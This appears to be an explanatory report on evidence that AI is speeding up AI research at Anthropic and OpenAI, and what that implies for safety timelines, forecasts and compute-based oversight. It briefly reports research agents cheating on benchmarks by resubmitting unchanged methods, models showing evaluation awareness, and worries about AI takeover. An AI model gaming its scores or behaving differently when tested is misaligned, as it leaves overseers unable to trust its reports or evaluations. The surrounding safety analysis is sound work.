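METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has to compare models that took different tests, because a test that was hard in 2023 is too easy for a model from 2026. It does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the standard version, a model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

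on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The calculation looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and few scores link them to the public ones.

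METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several versions and puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

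The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a technical document Anthropic published with the model, had reported a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. That is a short period for judging whether a change in the rate will last.

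METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If a is 1 and a model's capability starts equal to a benchmark's difficulty, one unit of progress raises its score from 50% to 73%. If the model starts four units above, the same progress only raises its score from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. The index also mostly measures well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR is uncertain to what extent faster progress on these tasks carries over to less clearly defined work.

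### How much of the increase did AI cause?

The most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration is that training compute started growing faster. Its earlier growth can't explain the change, because that growth was already part of the rate before October 2025. METR had Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause.

Better data, new training methods and extra staff are still possible causes of the acceleration, besides AI assistance. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. If the overall rate is instead 1.3 times the old rate, the same 80% share means AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times, and if it is 3 times, to 2.6 times.

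The 80% is a judgement, because nobody can observe the same company over the same months without AI. METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the trend first steepened, and that AI's share has grown since. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and team members disagreed. METR had also thought beforehand that a large acceleration was unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who has questioned other estimates in this area, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

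Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In a May review, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey.

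It isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the same problem with an earlier, fourfold claim. On one strict reading, AI would have to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. The post says this is very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

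A twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made the work that takes up 55% of a typical project's time 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish about twice as fast. This calculation shows only that the two figures are consistent, and it isn't evidence that the twelvefold figure is correct.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon.

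METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back capabilities in the next 12 months. It takes this as a sign that progress could accelerate further, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding doesn't settle how well extra labour can replace experiments, since it is about the resources Anthropic expects to have, not a fixed supply of compute.

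### Did Anthropic only catch up?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, appeared around then and are a good alternative explanation for the timing. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this apparently industry-wide acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores also began rising about twice as fast, but only in late 2025. Each company's scores rose in a roughly straight line before and after its own change.

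Coding agents in 2024 weren't good enough to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. Nostalgebraist therefore questions whether coding agents caused Anthropic's, since Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025.

OpenAI's recent progress gives the argument some support. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. But this heavy use is recent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that before June, its agents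 still worked fewer total hours than its human researchers. The effect on finished models may not have appeared yet.

Dprkay instead suggests a large jump when Anthropic introduced the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump can look like faster growth when there are few data points. Suppose a company normally gains 15 points a year, and in one year a larger type of model adds another 8. That year's gain of 23 points is about 1.5 times the usual gain, even if the underlying rate hasn't changed. Dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump with no change in the later rate, and so argues for a smaller acceleration rather than none.

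More data should help separate these explanations. Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a steeper but fairly straight line if it adopted a better training method once, but the line should continue to bend upwards if better models keep making research faster. METR saw some signs that certain growth rates had recently increased again, and lists this as one reason its estimate could be too low. It also says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look too large.

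### What happened to "not yet twice as fast"?

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of research. Thezvi gives the card's estimate of the speed-up as at least 1.5. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report had similarly described research as significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". However, Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

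The private version of the August report was closer to METR's later conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

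The November assessment therefore weakens the September statement without disproving it. An acceleration of 1.9 is close to a doubling, and the confidence interval runs from well below two to well above it. Even if the current rate is double the old one, a few months of results can't show that the company will sustain it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

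### What can OpenAI's agents do without help?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, estimates that agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work.

| Type of task | Completed by agents on their own |
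|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, if agents always completed 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 20% to 50% would nearly double the overall rate, from 24% to 45%, with no improvement in the agents. Researchers could also be delegating harder tasks as the models get better, in which case the published increase would be smaller than the agents' real improvement.

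Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rate. By October the agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day. But an agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach also adds to these totals. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the activity figures don't establish faster scientific progress.

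One of OpenAI's surveys gives a more useful estimate because it asked what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If we take the first answer literally, 60% of a team with agents is about as useful as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as useful. That is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. However, the companies use different models, and researchers may be poor at judging a trade they have never had to make.

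In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from real work contradicts some prominent forecasts. He points out that OpenAI's and Google's agents handle much shorter tasks at work than benchmark trends suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. The changing mix of tasks makes the growth rate hard to interpret, but the low success rates are a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as a measure of how much research AI agents can take over.

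### Who supplied the ideas?

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the core ideas in two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central, though AI models helped implement them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), pretraining researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the same day as the report, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

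One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had started working well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on safety monitoring and on post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a finished product, still credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

These accounts are the most direct public evidence on AI's contribution to ideas, but they are a few people's recollections, and they don't measure how much any idea improved the model. Credit is also hard to divide between a person and Codex, because the person may ask the question that leads to a suggestion and then choose which of several suggestions to test.

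The researchers complained mostly about the agents' judgement. They said that agents lacked "research taste" and often produced poor work that needed careful checking before anyone used it at a larger scale. One pretraining researcher still thought he was better than the agents at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

METR's tests of public models point to the same weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to these tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations,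 and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

Neither task involves choosing between training methods, so they are imperfect tests of whether an agent can find good combinations. But they do show why progress in coding may not carry over to choosing methods. Reinforcement learning works best when a verifier can score an answer quickly, and the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

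### Measuring the work that Claude leads

Anthropic measures automation with its R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

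Thezvi quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads, which is doubtful given OpenAI's uneven success rates.

The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% referred to research time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up much of the work people still lead. This matches what METR heard about AI acting mainly as an assistant. It also means a large speed-up doesn't require a high score on the index.

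### How much of the gain comes from recombination?

No public measure distinguishes gains due to recombination from gains due to faster coding, debugging and monitoring. An agent that writes and debugs code quickly mainly reduces the time and labor each test takes, while one that finds better combinations of known methods raises the share of tests that succeed. Either change produces more discoveries from the same budget, as in Weitzman's model, and AECI could rise by the same amount in both cases.

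The indirect evidence suggests that easier testing has contributed more so far. OpenAI's agents do best at monitoring runs and answering technical questions, and its researchers still credit people with most of the core ideas. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, though the company points out that it also had much more compute.

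But the amount of text is a poor guide to an idea's value. The modification Codex suggested made a researcher's idea work, though it may have taken only one sentence. It was recombination if it brought in a method from elsewhere, and tuning if it only adjusted a setting.

The data that METR saw inside Anthropic might allow a better estimate. It included measures of algorithmic efficiency, internal documents on autonomous research contributions, and information about which staff were responsible for which progress. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimates of algorithmic progress are redacted and that METR published no separate figures for AI's contribution to each stage of training. Even with all of this data, someone would have to classify each improvement by whether it combined known methods, changed a setting or fixed a bug.

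## How does faster discovery change the time left for safety work?

If AI progress doubles its old rate, a capability that was six years away arrives in three. The calculation is a simple division:

time left = remaining work ÷ acceleration factor,

where the remaining work is in years of progress at the old rate. Anything that takes a fixed amount of calendar time suffers accordingly. With a factor of 2, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic, a six-month safety test spans a year of old-rate progress. If dprkay's reading of METR's chart is right, Anthropic's capability index now rises by about 15 points in six months, compared with 7 or 8 before. By the time the results of a test arrive, the model it examined is further behind the newest one.

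This division is correct only if all the remaining work speeds up equally. Suppose four of the six years are research on algorithms and data, which now goes twice as fast, and the other two are data centre construction, which does not speed up. If construction has to wait for the research, the total is four years, not three. METR's factor also covers only well-specified tasks, so a capability that depends on judgement could take longer than three years even if the index keeps rising at double its old rate.

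Safety research may not speed up by the same amount as capability research. Suppose safety work needs four years at the old pace to be ready for this capability, which would have arrived in six. If only capability research doubles its pace, the capability arrives in three years, with a quarter of the safety work still undone. If both double, safety work takes two years, and its margin shrinks from two years to one. To finish within the three years, safety research has to go at least 1.33 times as fast as before. If one of its four years can't be shortened, for example because it consists of a long trial or the passage of a law, the rest has to go at least 1.5 times as fast.

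### If the acceleration factor keeps changing

The factor could grow if better models keep making research faster, or fall back if agents use up the easy combinations. If it starts at 2 and doubles every d years, the progress made after t years, measured in years at the old rate, is

2d(2^(t/d) − 1) / ln 2.

The table applies this to the capability that was six years away.

| Acceleration factor | Time until the capability arrives | Old-rate progress in the last six months before it arrives |
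|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | 6 years | 6 months |
| 2 for one year, then back to 1 | 5 years | 6 months |
| Stays at 2 | 3 years | 12 months |
| Starts at 2, doubles every two years | 2.1 years | 22 months |
| Starts at 2, doubles every year | 1.6 years | 31 months |

If AI speeds up research by a factor that grows over time, it shortens the final months before a dangerous model the most. That is also when developers first have models similar enough to the dangerous one to be worth testing. A safety team that postponed its main experiments until then would have far less time than the average pace of research suggests.

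### How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario of rapid progress *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts several times a year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

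The November revision was much larger. Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

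Their main reason was METR's report, which they took to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. On that reading, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then estimated new dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
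|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulated futures in which the factor is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

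The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods use figures from the same company over the same few months. The earliest date also comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to have a factor of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, the predicted date was later.

A forecaster who had given a factor of 1.7 only a 4% chance should consider that METR's estimate may be too high. If METR's findings were five times as likely when the factor is that high as when it is not, the 4% would rise to 17%. If they were 20 times as likely, it would rise to 45%. The size of the revision therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusts evidence that Anthropic has mostly redacted. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary. They published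 quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

Other people who follow the field also changed their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. He would still be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slowed development. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

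According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), predictions of disaster within months are outliers even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such risks are more likely a few years away. The article also describes them as a small world. If several of them revise their dates after reading the same report, those revisions aren't independent pieces of evidence.

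### Why other forecasts are decades later

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, about six months before METR's assessment appeared. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

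The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have very good records of predicting world events, gave a median date of 2047. Once we include the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These last two figures are approximate because they combine medians of separate answers.

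The institute differs from the AI Futures Project partly because they use different definitions. AI could take over AI research without being able to do every office job at a reasonable cost. But AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to what the institute means by AGI, and the two groups also disagree greatly about that.

The panel's short-term forecasts already look low. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, at an 80% success rate. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI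 companies slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier. But we can't infer much from 18 months of forecasts about whether a date more than twenty years away is wrong by five years or by twenty.

The sceptics rely more on what AI does in everyday work. From the companies' own data, Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Closing a 33-fold gap requires about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months, but five years if it doubled once a year. The slow growth at OpenAI between June and October is therefore more important to Naam's case than the gap itself.

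Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If that is right, progress could slow once companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly. METR ruled out only one such input, faster growth in training compute, as an explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic.

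### Can AI systems speed up safety research too?

Much safety research consists of changing how a model is trained and measuring the result, so the same agents could help with it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models. These were sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, obeying harmful requests disguised by "jailbreaks", following instructions hidden in data, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of the goal). Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

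Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a way to train a small open model, and trained it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The score on each safety benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

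For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the agents needed a variety of tests.

The agents mostly adapted and combined known methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. For jailbreaks, they combined extra safety training with a technique that edits the internal signal controlling whether a model refuses. In one test on sycophancy, removing the survey of earlier methods cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the result suggests that access to existing methods helped.

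A language model rated the novelty of the winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for ideas from human researchers. When the agents could submit only methods that the model rated as novel enough, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary ones. In a separate audit, where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the novel method was much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

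Twenty-eight safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each, produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would still average about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

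Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose the tests, agents could search for methods, and people could then refine the best ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference to its results, so agents may not need much direction on these problems.

An early experiment with a much stronger model also went fairly well. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The trained model scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples. Neither score measures safety beyond these ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further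 training on other tasks.

### Which kind of research is easier to score?

Chen and colleagues worry that safety may still improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A developer can measure in minutes whether a training trick reduces a small model's error, but some safety failures may appear only when an agent works on its own for days. In 48 hours, one processor can run 96 half-hour tests but only one two-day test.

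Rare failures are even harder to score. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, a developer has to watch it complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure. Nobody can write a benchmark for a failure that no one has noticed, or that only occurs once models become more capable.

Even if agents are equally good at both kinds of research, this difference could make safety research fall behind. Suppose agents speed up easily scored work 20-fold and leave the rest unchanged. If 80% of capability research is easy to score, capability research as a whole goes 4.2 times as fast. If only 50% of safety research is easy to score, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast. In the earlier example, the capability would then arrive after 1.4 years, but the safety work would take 2.1 years.

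But these shares aren't fixed, since researchers can turn many safety problems into good tests. Public benchmarks already exist for all ten failures in the study. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a repeatable test, and developing better ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. They also propose training models to predict which long experiments are worth running. Agents could help with all of this. Capability research also has a part that is hard to score. OpenAI's researchers, for example, complained about their agents' taste.

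This reply is convincing for failures that people can already recognise. It is weaker for a model that behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested, since optimising the test score could then hide the problem. An automated researcher's mistakes are also easier to miss in research without clear tests. Even with strict rules and automatic checks, 39 of the 1,601 methods in the study involved cheating. Most were repeat submissions of an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result.

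Progress on the broader problems seems slow so far. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an October conference of AI researchers, company executives and activists. Most attendees seemed to think that nobody had made a major advance since the previous year on the hardest questions, such as whether people can keep control of AI. Capability progress, meanwhile, felt "blistering". This is one attendee's impression, but we would expect this pattern if AI helps most with failures that already have benchmarks.

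### How long would a lead last?

A company with the best model could use its lead to test that model for longer before building the next one. Methods made from published components make this harder, because copying a good combination takes much less work than finding it. If one promising combination in 20 works, the first developer needs about 20 tests to find one that does. A rival that reads about the result can start with that combination. The rival may still need further tests, since many published changes to the Transformer failed to help in a different codebase, and it needs enough compute to train a comparable model.

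Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make it even easier to follow a leader, because other developers can build on the finished model as well as the method. When a leader speeds up, the effect on its lead depends on whether these followers speed up too. The table shows an illustrative case in which the followers start six months behind and the leader then doubles its pace for a year.

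| What happens to the followers | Capability gap after a year, in months of old-rate progress | Time they need to close it if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| They double their pace too | 6 | 3 months |
| They copy each advance six months later | 12 | 6 months |
| They continue at the old pace | 18 | 18 months |

In the first row, the leader is as far ahead in capability as before but has half as much time to spend on safety, so it could no longer finish a six-month test before the followers caught up. In the second row, the leader would have just enough time for the test. The followers might take longer than six months to catch up if some of the leader's advances remained secret after it stopped.

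Anthropic has used this argument to justify secrecy. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the company redacted METR's report partly because publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". But the redactions keep outside researchers from checking the evidence they would base their own safety plans on.

Secrecy may also protect a recombination less well than a new basic component. Rivals have the same published parts and similar language models, and Tang and Yang found that even different models tend to propose similar ideas. A rival's agents could therefore find the same combination without any leak. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher developed in the near future, and maybe the model's weights. Stolen weights would eliminate the lead in that model almost at once, though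 the thief would still need enough chips to run many copies.

Safety methods can spread as easily as capability methods. Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks, so a trailing developer can adopt their methods without repeating the search. A leading developer could therefore publish its safety methods and keep its capability methods secret, but some components serve both purposes. For power seeking, 95% of the agents' proposals used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Developers can also use this technique to make a model more capable.

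## How can oversight keep up with capabilities built from known parts?

Many governments use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, to decide which AI models deserve close scrutiny. Developers can estimate it before training, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But combining a finished model with known methods can make it much more capable with little or no further training, so systems with the same training compute can differ greatly in capability.

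### What a compute threshold misses

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data before release. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold on other grounds, and it can change the threshold.

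Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The developer then adds a known method that needs 1% more compute and improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The official count rises to 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although the model performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Gains of this size were already common in 2023. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviewed post-training enhancements such as web browsers and other tools, better prompts, scaffolding (code that organises repeated calls to a model), ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Most of them improved results more than training with five times the compute would have, and some more than training with twenty times the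 compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues took these figures from published results on particular tasks and ran no new experiments. A browser may help a model as much as a large increase in training compute on questions about current events, but not help it at all with algebra, so a fivefold gain on one benchmark doesn't make a model generally equivalent to one trained with five times the compute.

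The more recent *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from about 10% to about 25% during 2025, and that improvements like this came largely without larger training runs. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which uses training compute, so the EU's count would include some of that compute. But rewriting an agent's code, which improved results in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment, adds nothing to the count.

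Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability. At the 2.8-fold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would need only 10^23. Small models may benefit less, because some of the largest past gains grew with scale. The Commission could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would also cover many small models that pose little risk.

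The largest developers' models are above the threshold even without enhancements. For these models, the problem is that an enhancement doesn't change their status under it.

### Testing a model more than once

A test before release covers only the tools and methods that testers think to try. If they repeated the test every three months, a new enhancement would go undetected for about six weeks on average and three months at most. They could also retest a model after specific events, such as its developer giving it a new tool or someone publishing a method that worked on a similar model.

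Testers would have to decide how much computation to allow. If a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, someone who can recognise a correct answer and makes three independent attempts will succeed 66% of the time. Extra attempts are also getting cheaper. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

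AI companies can also spend far more computation on running their models than outsiders can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests a ratio of very roughly 10,000 to one. A tester with a small computing budget could easily underestimate what the same model does inside the company.

The number of combinations is a problem for testers as well as researchers. Testers could have agents search for the strongest combinations, because benchmark scores give quick feedback. But the results would be hard to interpret if the model behaved differently under test. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Also, if a developer has already published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them after a worrying result.

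Tests tied to release would miss models that a company keeps for itself. Anthropic's August risk report described one such model, Model 2. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. But on Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month's progress. A regulator who tracked only the general index could have missed a substantial improvement in the model's usefulness for research.

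### What do the companies' own thresholds require?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI R&D automation. In principle, these cover any model that helps enough with research, no matter how the company made it more capable.

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy called for new security protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. METR criticised the company's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold. A LessWrong post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the policy's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", which means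 the company would make two years of progress in one.

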